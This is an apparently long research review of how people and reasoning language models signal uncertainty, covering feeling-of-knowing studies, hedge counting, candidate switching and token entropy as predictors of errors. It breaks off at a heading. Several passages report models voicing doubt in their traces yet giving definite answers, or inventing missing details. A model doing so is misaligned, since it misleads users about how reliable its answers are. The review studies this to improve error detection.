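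On deceptive questions, a stronger feeling of knowing went with a worse result for 24 of the 30 students. The effect was small, since a gamma of −0.18 corresponds to an AUROC between 0.41 and 0.5. The test contributed to the effect, because Koriat used the most common wrong answers as the wrong options. A student with Sydney vaguely in mind would see Sydney among the options, and might have done better if the wrong option had been Perth.

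The reversal may disappear when people have time to search their memory. In a third experiment, 18 students searched for 30 seconds before giving their estimates. On deceptive questions, they were right 50% of the time when the feeling was weak and 47% when it was strong, which is not a reliable difference. The group was small, but the result fits Koriat's view that people consider the content of what they remember only later in the search. People may therefore be most easily misled by their earliest feeling about a question.

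#### Several wrong answers

Most deceptive questions do not have one popular wrong answer. Everyone who got the capital of Uganda wrong said Entebbe instead of Kampala, but about half of the deceptive questions drew four or more different wrong answers. A person weighing the evidence should feel less sure when several answers compete. But students' quick estimates averaged 78% both for questions with three or fewer different wrong answers and for those with more.

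Koriat concludes that people's quick feelings of knowing reflect how much comes to mind, whether or not it is consistent. This assumes that a question that draws many answers from a group also brings several to each person's mind, which the experiment did not check. Koriat also cites an opposite result from Schreiber and Nelson (1994), who found weaker feelings of knowing for words with more associations.

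Many of the misleading feelings came from a real memory of the wrong answer. In the third experiment, Koriat asked students whether the option they had picked was the one they had been trying to recall. When they had recalled no answer to a deceptive question and then picked the wrong option, they said yes 54% of the time. For example, someone may feel sure they would recognize Australia's capital because they are thinking of Sydney, when the capital is Canberra.

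### Tip-of-the-tongue states with nothing to recall

People can even feel that a word is about to come when there is no word to recall. In the early 1990s, Steven Smith and colleagues used invented animals with invented names to control what people had learned. Schwartz (1998), in *Illusory Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, showed people fictional animals, some with names and some without. Some participants had tip-of-the-tongue states for animals shown without names. An invented name offers the same control in tests of language models, since a model can't have stored facts about it.

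In a second experiment, Schwartz mixed general-knowledge questions with questions that had no correct answer. All 31 participants had at least one tip-of-the-tongue state on an unanswerable question, so the illusion is common, but each person could still have had it on only a few questions. *Do We Know What We Know*, a later student project, used 20 unanswerable questions from Schwartz's study. If Schwartz asked everyone all 20, the lowest possible rate is 5%, or one illusory state per person.

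These illusions are hard to reconcile with a monitor that detects the stored answer, but they don't rule one out. Someone looking at an unnamed animal may be close to recalling another animal's name, and an unanswerable question may resemble one that has an answer. Either way, a tip-of-the-tongue state doesn't show that the person has stored an answer to the question.

The details people seem to recall in a tip-of-the-tongue state can also be illusory. Huebert, McNeely-White and Cleary (2023) call this "illusory partial recollective access" in *On the relationship between tip-of-the-tongue states and partial recollective experience*. Scientific American's *That Tip-of-the-Tongue Feeling May Be an Illusion* suggests that the whole experience may be largely illusory, which seems too strong, since people in Brown and McNeill's experiment knew some of the letters of the missing word. Schwartz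 and colleagues (2000) also found, in *The phenomenology of real and illusory tip-of-the-tongue states*, that people were more likely to recognize the right answer after a strong tip-of-the-tongue state than after a weak one.

### Long searches

A long search for an answer may itself produce misleading feelings. Janet Metcalfe (1986) gave people insight problems, whose solutions tend to come suddenly, and had them repeatedly rate their "warmth", or how close they felt to the solution. Warmth usually stayed low until just before a correct solution, but more often rose gradually before a wrong one. One explanation is that people can build up a plausible wrong solution step by step and feel that they are making progress.

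Ackerman (2014) found that people lower their standard for an answer the longer they work on a problem. Someone who would reject a doubtful solution after ten seconds may accept an equally doubtful one after a minute. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) review research on how people monitor their reasoning and problem solving. A person solving a problem can construct an answer they never learned, so these results may not apply to recall.

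Koriat's third experiment offers a little evidence about answers that students came up with only after an initial failure. On ordinary questions, 53% of these late answers were correct, compared with 75% of first answers. On deceptive questions, the figures were 17% and 30%. But the late figures come from only six or seven students, and the questions they failed at first were probably harder, so the drop doesn't show that students had lowered their standard.

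### When the feeling can be trusted

Deceptive questions are unusual, so Koriat had to collect them from earlier studies and run several pretests to find enough. On most questions, people who can't recall the right answer think of little, rather than of a wrong answer. For example, a person who sees 100 words might later recall only 27 of them and add three that were not on the list. They have forgotten most of the list, but 90% of the words that came to mind are correct.

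How much comes to mind is then a good guide, as it was with the letter strings. Across 37 of the ordinary questions in Koriat's first experiment, the number of students who gave any answer correlated at 0.92 with the number who gave the right one. Across the deceptive questions, it correlated at 0.94 with the number who gave a wrong one.

Students' estimates also depended on whether their answer was right. In the first experiment, the average estimate was 95% when they had recalled the right answer, 84% when they had recalled a wrong one and 59% when they had recalled none. Recalling a wrong answer therefore raised the estimate by 25 points over recalling none, and recalling the right one added only 11 more. Ease of recall may explain those 11 points. In the five-second experiment, students wrote down answers to 12% of ordinary questions and 7% of deceptive ones, although the two sets had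 drawn about equally many answers when students had more time.

Familiarity is also usually a good guide, because people tend to learn the answers to questions they see often. In Schunn and colleagues' experiment, people's choice between retrieving and calculating predicted whether they could give the right answer in time, with a gamma of 0.82 for multiplication problems and 0.87 for sharp problems (AUROCs of at most 0.91 and 0.94). Familiarity misled people mainly when the experimenters showed them the numbers or the problem without letting them learn the answer.

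A feeling of knowing can therefore be trusted when the question has an answer, the person became familiar with the question while learning that answer, and most of what comes to mind is right. It is also more reliable when the questions differ in how much they bring to mind. When questions brought almost nothing to mind, students gave suitably low estimates, but these did not distinguish the answers they would recognize from those they would not.

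People can't easily tell from the feeling itself whether these conditions hold, but other people's answers can help. Koriat sorted the questions by how some students answered them, and the sorting predicted how reliable the feelings of knowing were among students who had no answer. If someone has a strong feeling that they know the capital of Australia, learning that most people wrongly say Sydney gives them a good reason to doubt it.

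## Hedging and expressions of doubt in the trace

In the moss example, the model writes that it is not sure of either year and then answers 1847. Such doubt is the most obvious warning a trace could contain. To test how well it predicts errors, researchers have to quantify it, and their results depend on how they do so.

### How researchers count hedges

The simplest way to detect hedging is to look for words from a fixed list. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, counted words such as "maybe", "perhaps", "might", "could", "seems", "however" and "hmm". Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, applied a standard dictionary of tentative words to the short explanations that models gave when labeling what teachers said in class. They found that explanations of wrong labels were five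 times more likely to rely on hedges. But the models wrote these explanations to justify a label, so they are not reasoning traces.

A fixed list of hedging words picks up some uses that express no doubt. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a confident trace on a mathematics problem that contains "I could compute directly". Zollicoffer and colleagues' list counts "could" as a hedge, but here it only introduces a calculation. A fixed list also misses expressions of doubt that its makers did not think of, and models differ in how they express doubt.

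Researchers can instead learn a list of phrases for each model. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, start with words that several language models associate with doubt or with checking an answer. They then collect every phrase of one to three words that appears in at least 9 of 90 sample traces from the model being studied. They use an embedding model, which represents meanings as lists of numbers, to measure how similar each phrase is to the two groups of words. Phrases clearly closer to the doubt words become hedge markers, those clearly closer to the checking words become verify markers, and the rest are discarded. The method doesn't require knowing which answers were right, but it misses doubts phrased in unusual ways.

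Zhang and colleagues use the correct answers to choose their phrases, keeping those whose counts best predict whether a model solved a problem. They then sort these into confident and uncertain phrases. For GPT-OSS-20B, "wait" was the most predictive. Lists made this way can include phrases that reflect the subject matter rather than the model's confidence. Their uncertain phrases include "no solution" and "approximately", which may be correct statements about a mathematics problem.

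A third method is to have another model judge the text. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label whether each trace expressed doubt. A judge model can use context to recognize that "I could compute" is not a hedge. On 600 mathematics traces, GPT-4o's labels agreed fairly well with those of three other judge models (a kappa of 0.71–0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a trace with one "maybe" from a trace with thirty. GPT-4o also had access to the correct answer, so errors in a trace might have affected GPT-4o's label for that trace.

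With any of these methods, a hedge may be unrelated to whether the model can recall the answer. A model that writes "I'm not sure whether they want the year of collection or of publication" may be able to recall both years.

### SELFDOUBT's hedge-to-verify ratio

Pandey and colleagues reason that a doubt matters less if the model goes on to check it. They therefore divide the number of hedges in a trace, *h*, by the number of verify markers, *v*, plus one:

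HVR = h / (v + 1)

The added one avoids division by zero. Suppose a model writes this trace about the moss:

| Sentence | Hedges | Verify markers |
|---|---|---|
| The description might be from 1843. | 1 ("might") | 0 |
| I am not sure, because the book came out in 1847. | 1 ("not sure") | 0 |
| Let me check: 1847 fits the book. | 0 | 1 ("let me check") |
| So it was 1847. | 0 | 0 |

The ratio is 2 / (1 + 1), or 1. Without the third sentence it would be 2, and with one more check it would be about 0.67. A trace with no hedges scores 0 however many checks it contains.

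A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but when it recalls a date without search, it can only compare the date with other things it remembers, which may also be wrong. In Ma and Hewitt's trace about *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the model wrote "Let's check" while repeating the wrong author. Under the ratio, that phrase would count as a reason to trust the answer.

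Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of multiple-choice questions: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The ratio predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for the length of the trace. Adding the model's confidence, which it gave as a percentage when asked, raised the average to 0.790. The companies that run three of the models provide only summaries of the traces, and the ratio did slightly worse on those summaries (0.729) than on full traces (0.767).

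Traces without hedges led to a correct answer 96.1% of the time (1,330 of 1,384). The rate was at least 90% for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced only seven such traces, four of them with correct answers. Across all the tests, about 80% of answers were right, which implies that traces with at least one hedge still led to a right answer about 75% of the time. A hedge was therefore a poor sign that an answer was wrong, even though the absence of hedges was a good sign that it was right. Predicting a wrong answer whenever a trace contains a hedge would give an AUROC of only about 0.63.

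All these figures compare different questions, so some of the success probably comes from models hedging more on hard questions. The tests also included the correct answer among the options. Calderon and colleagues found with reverse questions that a model that can't produce a name may still recognize it in a list. Doubt may therefore work differently when the model has to recall the name.

### Doubt about facts in biographies

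*Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026) studies a task closer to factual recall. Xu had five models write biographies from memory and examined the reasoning traces they wrote beforehand. The models were smaller than DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and were trained on its output.

One judge model removed sentences that only planned the biography, such as remarks about its structure. A judge then rated each remaining sentence as speculation, low certainty or high certainty. Xu broke the traces and the biographies into single facts, checked them against Wikipedia, and matched each fact in a biography to the sentences in the trace that supported it. This links each expression of doubt to a particular fact, which counting hedges in a whole trace does not do.

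In the models with at least 8 billion parameters, facts stated with more certainty were correct more often "to some degree". Smaller models did not show this relationship. Xu describes the results as preliminary and gives no figures, so they can't be converted to an AUROC. Removing facts that rested on speculation or low certainty could make the biographies more accurate, but it also left them with fewer facts.

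Two further tests suggest that a trace contains useful information but can also mislead. When Xu asked the models to judge whether a fact was true, they were more easily misled when given the whole trace than when given the fact alone. A small classifier trained for the same task did best when it received both the fact and the matching sentences, but it still relied heavily on features of the fact, such as how general it was. A model can more easily get right that someone was a politician than the year they were elected, and it is likely to sound surer of it. Some of the link between certainty and correctness may therefore arise because easier facts lead to both.

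### Doubt that the answer drops

Xu's models included high-certainty facts in the biography only slightly more often than doubtful ones, so many of the facts hedged in the trace still appeared there.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *AbstentionBench* with questions that have no definite answer. For example, someone asks how much of a drug to give their dog, which was prescribed 5 mg/kg, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 such questions, and the right response is to say what is missing or to decline. Two reasoning models did this 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and they often made up the missing information.

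Kirichenko and colleagues normally showed the judge model only the final answer. When they also showed it the trace, it found more expressions of uncertainty, even though the models had still given definite answers. Someone reading only the answers would have missed these warnings. But the judge also raised more false alarms, counting responses as abstentions when the questions did have answers. This was a particular problem for s1.1, a model whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and question its own work.

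*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), from a team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes the same mismatch on new questions, including college coursework and word puzzles. The team had GPT-4.1-mini compare how certain the trace and the answer sounded. Models often expressed clear uncertainty in the trace and then gave a very definite answer.

These results explain why a system might need to read the trace, but they don't show that doubt predicts failed recall. A model can tell from the question alone that a dog's weight is missing, but it would need some information about its own memory to doubt 1847 for the right reason.

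Training may encourage models to leave doubts expressed in the trace out of their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models at successive stages of training and found that the models became worse at declining to answer after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This reward gives a model no incentive to carry a doubt from its trace into its answer, since a correct guess earns full credit.

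### Hedges in final answers

Some doubt appears in the answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how informative this doubt is to the reader. They asked five models 142 factual questions, 59 from TriviaQA and the rest from tests of geography, medicine, law and common misconceptions. Each question had a clear version and one with a crucial detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting, so the results apply to hedges in answers, not traces.

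People rated each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), ordinary or emphatic. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and the others 40.2%. Despite this difference, hedging predicted wrong answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56.

Hedging is a weak sign of a wrong answer, mainly because the models rarely hedged. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If we pair a random wrong answer with a random right one, only the wrong one has a hedge in 22% of pairs and only the right one in 8%. The other 70% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.57. The published figure, which also distinguishes ordinary answers from emphatic ones, is almost the same. Gamma, which ignores ties, is 0.45. That is higher than the 0.28 for students' feelings of knowing in Nelson and colleagues' study, although the students' AUROC was higher, at about 0.64.

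The percentages imply that the models gave about 1,169 answers, of which 518 were wrong. A system that withheld every hedged answer would stop 128 wrong answers and 72 right ones. It would let through the other 390 wrong answers, and the error rate among released answers would fall only from 44% to 40%.

Removing the crucial detail from the questions raised the error rate from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the models did not hedge their wrong answers significantly more often (27.3%, against 22.3% for the clear questions). They asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise mostly answered as if nothing were missing. Even on the clear questions, hedges appeared in 22.3% of wrong answers and 8.2% of right ones, which again gives an AUROC of about 0.57.

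After Sadi and colleagues adjusted for differences between questions and between models, the models still hedged more when they were wrong, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the link between hedging and errors. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have suppressed some hedges, so models might express more doubt in ordinary use.

### How training multiplies expressions of doubt

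Hedges are much more common in reasoning traces than in ordinary chat models' responses, but they can also become habitual. Nyandwi and colleagues compared reasoning models with chat models, mostly from the same families, using 15,282 responses from 15 models on logic, mathematics, exam questions and problems with images. Expressions of doubt appeared in 25–85% of the reasoning models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 4–28% of the chat models' responses.

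They measure how informative a behavior is by what they call its lift:

lift = P(correct | behavior present) − P(correct | behavior absent)

On the text-only tasks, expressing doubt had a lift of −13.9 percentage points, which means that responses containing doubt were correct less often. For comparison, the gap in Sadi and colleagues' study is a lift of −23.8 points. If *d* is the share of responses with doubt and *c* the share that are correct, a yes-or-no sign with a negative lift has

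AUROC = 1/2 + |lift| × d(1 − d) / (2c(1 − c))

When half of the responses express doubt and 70% of all responses are correct, a lift of −13.9 points gives an AUROC of about 0.58. More frequent hedging therefore doesn't by itself make hedging a better predictor of wrong answers.

Most of this weak signal may come from how difficult the problems are. Nyandwi and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, then compared responses to the same problem. In the reasoning version, responses that expressed doubt were correct about as often as those that didn't (a difference of +0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero). In the chat version, which hedged less, responses that expressed doubt were correct 9.4 points less often. The reasoning model's hedging seems to have depended on the problem, not on whether the particular attempt would succeed.

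Nyandwi and colleagues tested two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, one for reasoning and one for chat, after they had learned from example responses but before any reinforcement learning. On mathematics and exam questions, the reasoning version expressed doubt in 33.1% of its responses and the chat version in 1.0%. Rewards for correct answers therefore can't be the only reason that reasoning models hedge so much, and they may learn much of it by imitating examples.

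A prompt can have the same effect. When the researchers told a reasoning model to express doubt at every step, the share of mathematics traces containing doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, while accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. Because nearly every trace then contained doubt, its presence could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Matching certainty to the strength of the reasoning had a far higher lift in the study. Responses in which the model did this were correct 79.6 points more often than the rest. But the judge was given the correct answer when it assessed the quality of the reasoning, and a system that has to warn of an error doesn't have that answer.

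Pandey and colleagues' AUROC of 0.751 looks much better than this, but the two studies measured different things. The hedge-to-verify ratio uses the number of hedges, so it can distinguish a trace with one "maybe" from one with thirty. Their study compares different questions, so difficulty can contribute to the score. The ratio also partly measures length. If a trace doubles in length and its two hedges and one check become four and two, the ratio rises from 1 to 1.33.

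### Whether detectors read the reasoning

A program that appears to detect errors from a reasoning trace may instead be relying on the final answer. To test for this, Zollicoffer and colleagues replaced each final answer with the correct one, leaving the reasoning unchanged, and in a separate test deleted the lines that announced the answer. A detector that relies on the reasoning should perform about equally well in both tests.

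They tested seven existing detectors on ten sampled traces per question, using five models and four tasks: tracking objects as people swap them, graduate-level science, mathematics, and judging claims about cause and effect. Several detectors failed. One of these, RACE, compares both the reasoning and the answers across samples. On the science questions with Google's Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC was 0.24, far below the 0.5 expected by chance, when every trace ended with the correct answer, and 0.59 when the answers were missing.

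Zollicoffer and colleagues then built their own detector, TRACT, from eleven simple features of the text. One is the trend in hedging, which the program measures by counting the hedges in each step and fitting a line to the counts. If four steps contain 0, 0, 1 and 2 hedges, the slope is 2.8 over the length of the trace, and the same counts in reverse order give −2.8. Increasing doubt raises the predicted risk of error.

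Averaged over the twenty combinations of model and task, TRACT had an AUROC of 0.67 with correct answers inserted and 0.68 with answers removed. Its results ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. The two averages were bound to be close because TRACT first discards the lines that announce the answer. More importantly, it still did better than chance on average, so the reasoning text contains some information about errors.

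It is unclear how much of that information comes from hedging, because Zollicoffer and colleagues never scored the hedging trend alone. They scored it as part of a group of five features that also includes the number and length of steps. That group did best on the questions about cause and effect, with an AUROC of 0.66. On mathematics and science, features that compare the wording of the ten samples worked better.

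The two tests also do not remove question difficulty as a confound. If a hard question makes a model hedge more towards the end, replacing the final answer does not change that.

### How doubt changes over a trace

The value of doubt as an early warning depends on how soon it distinguishes failures from successes. In Nyandwi and colleagues' traces, doubt first appeared about a third of the way through on average, well before the model stated its answer. However, a model may have committed to its answer internally long before stating it.

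Zhang and colleagues measured the density of confident and uncertain phrases in the traces of four reasoning models on about 120 competition mathematics problems. They divided each trace into stages, often 50, to track how it changed. When a model solved the problem, confident phrases were more common than uncertain ones and increased faster and faster, whereas uncertain phrases were more common when it failed.

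Their main indicator is the share of stages so far in which uncertain phrases outnumber confident ones. If that share passes a threshold, the system predicts failure. The indicator separated solved from unsolved problems with about 86% accuracy on problems not used to choose the phrases or the threshold. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was already accurate after the first 2% of the trace but became less accurate later, perhaps because the model began to repeat itself and accumulate errors.

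The result depends heavily on the phrase list. When Zhang and colleagues dropped a random half of the phrases, average accuracy fell from 85% to 67%, and for one model it fell to 51%, about chance level. They also warn that their signals may partly reflect problem difficulty. The problems came from contests of very different standards, so knowing the contest alone would help predict failure.

The failures also differed from most failures of recall. When Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, the models hit the limit on 97–100% of the problems they got wrong. The first 2% of such a response is at least 80 tokens. In Ma and Hewitt's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's traces averaged only 126 tokens when it failed to answer a SimpleQA question. Each 2% of a trace that long would contain two or three tokens, which leaves little room to express doubt.

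## Repeated candidates and uncertainty along the trace

A model can switch between 1843 and 1847 as its answer without writing "maybe" or "I am not sure". The candidate answers in a trace, and the probabilities the model assigned to its words as it wrote them, may therefore contain information that hedge counts miss.

### Several candidates, repeats and switches

A model can name several candidates, return to the same one, or switch its leading answer. These patterns may mean different things for recall, even though all three can look like indecision.

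| Pattern | Example | If recall is working | If recall is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several candidates | "It could be 1843, 1847 or 1851." | The model is still gathering related facts | No answer stands out |
| The same candidate again | "1847. Let me check. Yes, 1847." | Other facts the model recalls fit the answer | The model is repeating its own text |
| A switch | "It was 1843. No, the book came out in 1847." | A new fact has corrected an early guess | The model has dropped the right answer |

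Repeating one candidate answer is weak evidence that it is correct. In Ma and Hewitt's examples, a trace that kept repeating one author ended with the wrong one, while a trace that named several countries ended with the right one. Liu and Wang also saw models switch from right answers to wrong ones. Each new token depends on the text so far, so once a trace contains a year such as 1847, the model may write it again for that reason alone. Eight mentions of 1847 therefore shouldn't be counted as eight independent recalls.

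Cheng and colleagues found that traces repeated an answer far more often than they proposed a different one. The average trace had about 8 proposals, but about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer. Traces with two distinct answers had 11–17 proposals on average, depending on the model, and those with three or more had 17–27. A detector that only counted proposals would therefore confuse a model that keeps checking one answer with a model that switches among three. The tasks were mathematics and multiple-choice questions, whose answers are easier to check than a remembered date.

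A sentence counted as a proposal only if the model could plausibly have stopped soon after it. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counted, but "Maybe the answer is X" did not. In the moss trace, "The description might be from 1843" would not count either. The 87% therefore shows only that models seldom put forward a second answer as firmly as the first, and they may still often consider alternatives.

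How often a model repeats a candidate seems to depend on its confidence. Cheng and colleagues had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposal, then compared the activations for high and low ratings. When they pushed the activations toward high confidence partway through a trace, the model made about four fewer proposals. Pushing them toward low confidence added nearly five. Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the extra proposals were probably not needed to reach the right answer. A model that proposes 1847 eight times may be less confident than one that proposes it twice, but the repetition doesn't show that it is wrong more often.

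Switches are rarer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and sliding-block puzzles, and examined more than a million of the models' traces. GPT-4o labeled the traces in which a model abandoned one strategy for another. These made up about 6% of the total and usually had lower accuracy than the rest.

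A model is more likely to change its approach to a problem it is failing to solve, so the lower accuracy doesn't prove that switching is harmful. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told models to reconsider answers they had been uncertain about, accuracy rose, by 8.4 points on one set of mathematics problems. A spontaneous switch may still be a useful warning sign. But changing strategy differs from changing the leading answer, and a model trying to remember a year has few strategies to choose from.

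### Alternatives named in the trace

The best evidence that alternatives matter on factual questions comes from Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*. They put 270 open-ended questions, about 126 of which required only a fact, to a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The model gave each answer with a confidence rating from 0% to 100%. Podolak and Verma controlled how much it wrote beforehand by adding "Wait," to make it continue when it would have stopped early, and by cutting it off when it reached the limit.

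| Fact questions | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence with no trace | 51% | 0.66 |
| Confidence after about 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Spread of ten sampled answers | 47% | 0.89 |

The trace barely improved the model's answers, but it made the model's confidence a much better indicator of which ones were wrong. Across all 270 questions, average confidence in right answers stayed near 95% as the traces grew longer, while average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%.

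The last row of the table uses semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. A program samples ten answers that the model gives without reasoning, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. If every answer is 1847, the entropy is 0. Podolak and Verma suggest that a long trace does something similar in a single pass, because the model names other possible answers as it reasons and then bases its confidence on what it has written.

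To test this, they gave the trace to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked it to list every answer the first model had considered, then predict which one the first model would give. In their example, which asks where Charles Babbage was born, GPT-4o-mini gives Cambridge a probability of 90% and London 10%. A more even spread of probability across the candidates suggests more uncertainty in the trace.

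After traces of about 3,400 tokens, this measure predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for the first model's own confidence. The two measures agreed fairly well on individual questions, with a rank correlation of 0.57. A reader with no access to the first model's activations could therefore recover most of the useful information in its confidence rating. These figures cover all 270 questions, half of them mathematics, so the result for facts alone could differ.

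Some information about errors exists before any reasoning, even if a model can't put it into words. In Podolak and Verma's study, the model's confidence on fact questions predicted whether its answers were correct better than chance, even without a reasoning trace. First-token entropy also predicts errors in direct answers from other models. Podolak and Verma's conclusion that the model has no direct access to its own uncertainty and has to discover it by writing is therefore stronger than their evidence.

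The second model could have used remarks about confidence in the trace as well as the candidates. The prompt told the first model to keep reevaluating its confidence, and one trace about a museum contains remarks such as "I'm pretty confident about that". Extra computation may also help, as it did in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with "Let me think." Repeating that experiment with confidence ratings would show how much of the benefit depends on naming alternatives.

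#### How far this resembles accessibility

The result resembles Koriat's accessibility account, in which people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind. In both cases, the judgment can be fairly accurate without a direct check of memory, but it can also fail when the only candidate that comes up is wrong. For example, if a model's trace names only Sydney as the capital of Australia, it contains no alternative that would lower the model's confidence.

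People and the model differ, however, in how they respond to having more candidates. Koriat found that people's feelings of knowing were as strong for questions that drew many different wrong answers as for questions that drew few. DeepSeek's model was less confident when the candidates were more evenly matched by the second model's estimate. This may be partly because the two judgments are about different things. People with a feeling of knowing often have no answer and are predicting whether they will recognize it, so any related name may strengthen the feeling. The model had already chosen an answer, so each plausible alternative was a reason to doubt it.

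#### Counting the candidates

Direct tests of whether the number of candidates in a trace predicts errors on factual questions are hard to find. Podolak and Verma had a second model list the candidates, but they scored how evenly the model divided its prediction among them rather than counting them.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) use a closely related measure in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. They trained a model to reduce each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, then computed the share of names and other entities in the full trace that the short version leaves out. A high share suggests that the model that wrote the trace considered many entities it did not use. On HotpotQA, this share predicted errors in five models with an AUROC of only 0.51–0.57.

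The measure is crude because it counts many entities that are not candidates. If the moss trace mentioned Scotland and the short version did not, Scotland would count as much as 1843. Even so, the contrast with Podolak and Verma's result suggests that stray names reveal little and that how evenly the trace supports the candidates matters more. For example, a trace that mentions 1843 once and dismisses it is different from one that supports both years equally.

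### Following token uncertainty

A program with access to a model's token probabilities can measure uncertainty without interpreting the text. At each position *t* in the trace, it computes the same entropy as for the first token of an answer:

Hₜ = −Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

This gives a series of values that can rise and fall. Suppose, for simplicity, that a year is a single token:

| Text so far | Possible next tokens | Entropy |
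|---|---|---|
| "It was described in" | 1843 (50%), 1847 (40%), 1851 (10%) | 0.94 |
| "Let me check" | "that" (98%), "the" (2%) | 0.10 |
| "The botanist" | Four verbs (25% each) | 1.39 |

The highest entropy in the table comes from the choice of verb. The model could continue with "lived", "worked" or another verb and still assign a high probability to one year. High entropy at one token is therefore hard to interpret, so researchers usually look for patterns across many tokens.

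In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) reduce the series to an "uncertainty profile", which consists of the average uncertainty early, midway and late in the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to the values, and how well that line fits. They compute profiles for entropy and two other measures of uncertainty, applied both to the next token and to the model's eventual answer. A simple classifier then uses the profile to predict whether the answer is right.

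They tested five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it was 0.80 for one model but only 0.52–0.67 for the other four. Uncertainty was generally higher throughout the wrong traces and fell less as they went on.

One measure showed the opposite pattern. Grünefeld and colleagues estimated how much the probability of the final answer would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. They interpret a small change as a sign that the answer is close to what the model saw in training. The change was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones. They take this to mean that the models took poorly supported steps toward familiar wrong answers, much as people do when they name Sydney as Australia's capital. But the tasks were mathematics and logic, so the result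 only suggests what may happen in factual recall.

Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens, and they present this as early detection. But 300 tokens is early only in a long trace. GPT-OSS-20B's traces on SimpleQA averaged far fewer than 300 tokens, so on such questions the first 300 would usually cover the whole trace. The result also doesn't show that the models' answers were still undecided after 300 tokens. And because it compares different problems, some of the signal may reflect their difficulty.

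Uncertainty in sentences that propose answers may be less informative than expected. Cheng and colleagues found no significant relationship between the entropy of such a sentence and whether it was the model's last proposal.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures produce two patterns of token uncertainty. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, and its uncertainty up to that point predicts failure better than its uncertainty over the whole trace. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and including the uncertainty from each additional stretch of text improves the prediction.

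Late tokens provide little evidence of a committed failure because the model generates them as if the wrong answer were true. Once it has produced the wrong year, 1847, it can fluently explain how that year fits the book and the botanist's travels. The words in that explanation may be just as predictable as those that would follow the right year.

Averaging entropy over the whole trace makes the problem worse because it can shrink an early difference. Suppose entropy averages 1.0 over the first 20 tokens of a wrong trace and 0.5 over the first 20 of a right one, and both then continue for 180 tokens at 0.3. The difference is 0.5 over the first 20 tokens but only 0.05 over the whole trace (0.37 versus 0.32), which ordinary variation between traces could easily hide.

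To look for the two patterns, Thoria and colleagues computed five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the gap between the two most probable tokens. They took the average and maximum of each measure over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the whole trace. They compared how well the measures from each stretch predicted failure, using the area under the precision-recall curve. This area is larger when a detector catches more failures with fewer false alarms, and for a random detector it equals the failure rate.

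They classified 14 combinations of model and task as committed and nine as persistent, across mathematics, programming and graduate-level science questions. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations, including all 14 committed ones and six of the nine persistent ones. In the other three, the early and full traces did about equally well.

This is weaker evidence for two kinds of failure than it seems. Thoria and colleagues classified a combination as committed because an early part of the trace had predicted failure better than the whole trace, so the prediction that the early part would do better in committed combinations was bound to hold. The average advantage was also small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.020). For most committed combinations, the individual results were too uncertain to rule out zero advantage.

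The labels also describe groups of answers and can't be applied to a single trace. GPT-OSS-20B's failures counted as committed on competition mathematics and programming but persistent on grade-school mathematics and science questions. Some failures in each group may have followed the other pattern.

None of the tasks tested factual recall. Liu and Wang found that models often settle on an answer to Natural Questions at or near the start of a trace, so committed failure is probably common in factual recall. Any useful uncertainty would then appear in the first few tokens or before the trace begins, and a detector that averaged over the whole trace could miss it.

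### How reasoning hides uncertainty in the answer

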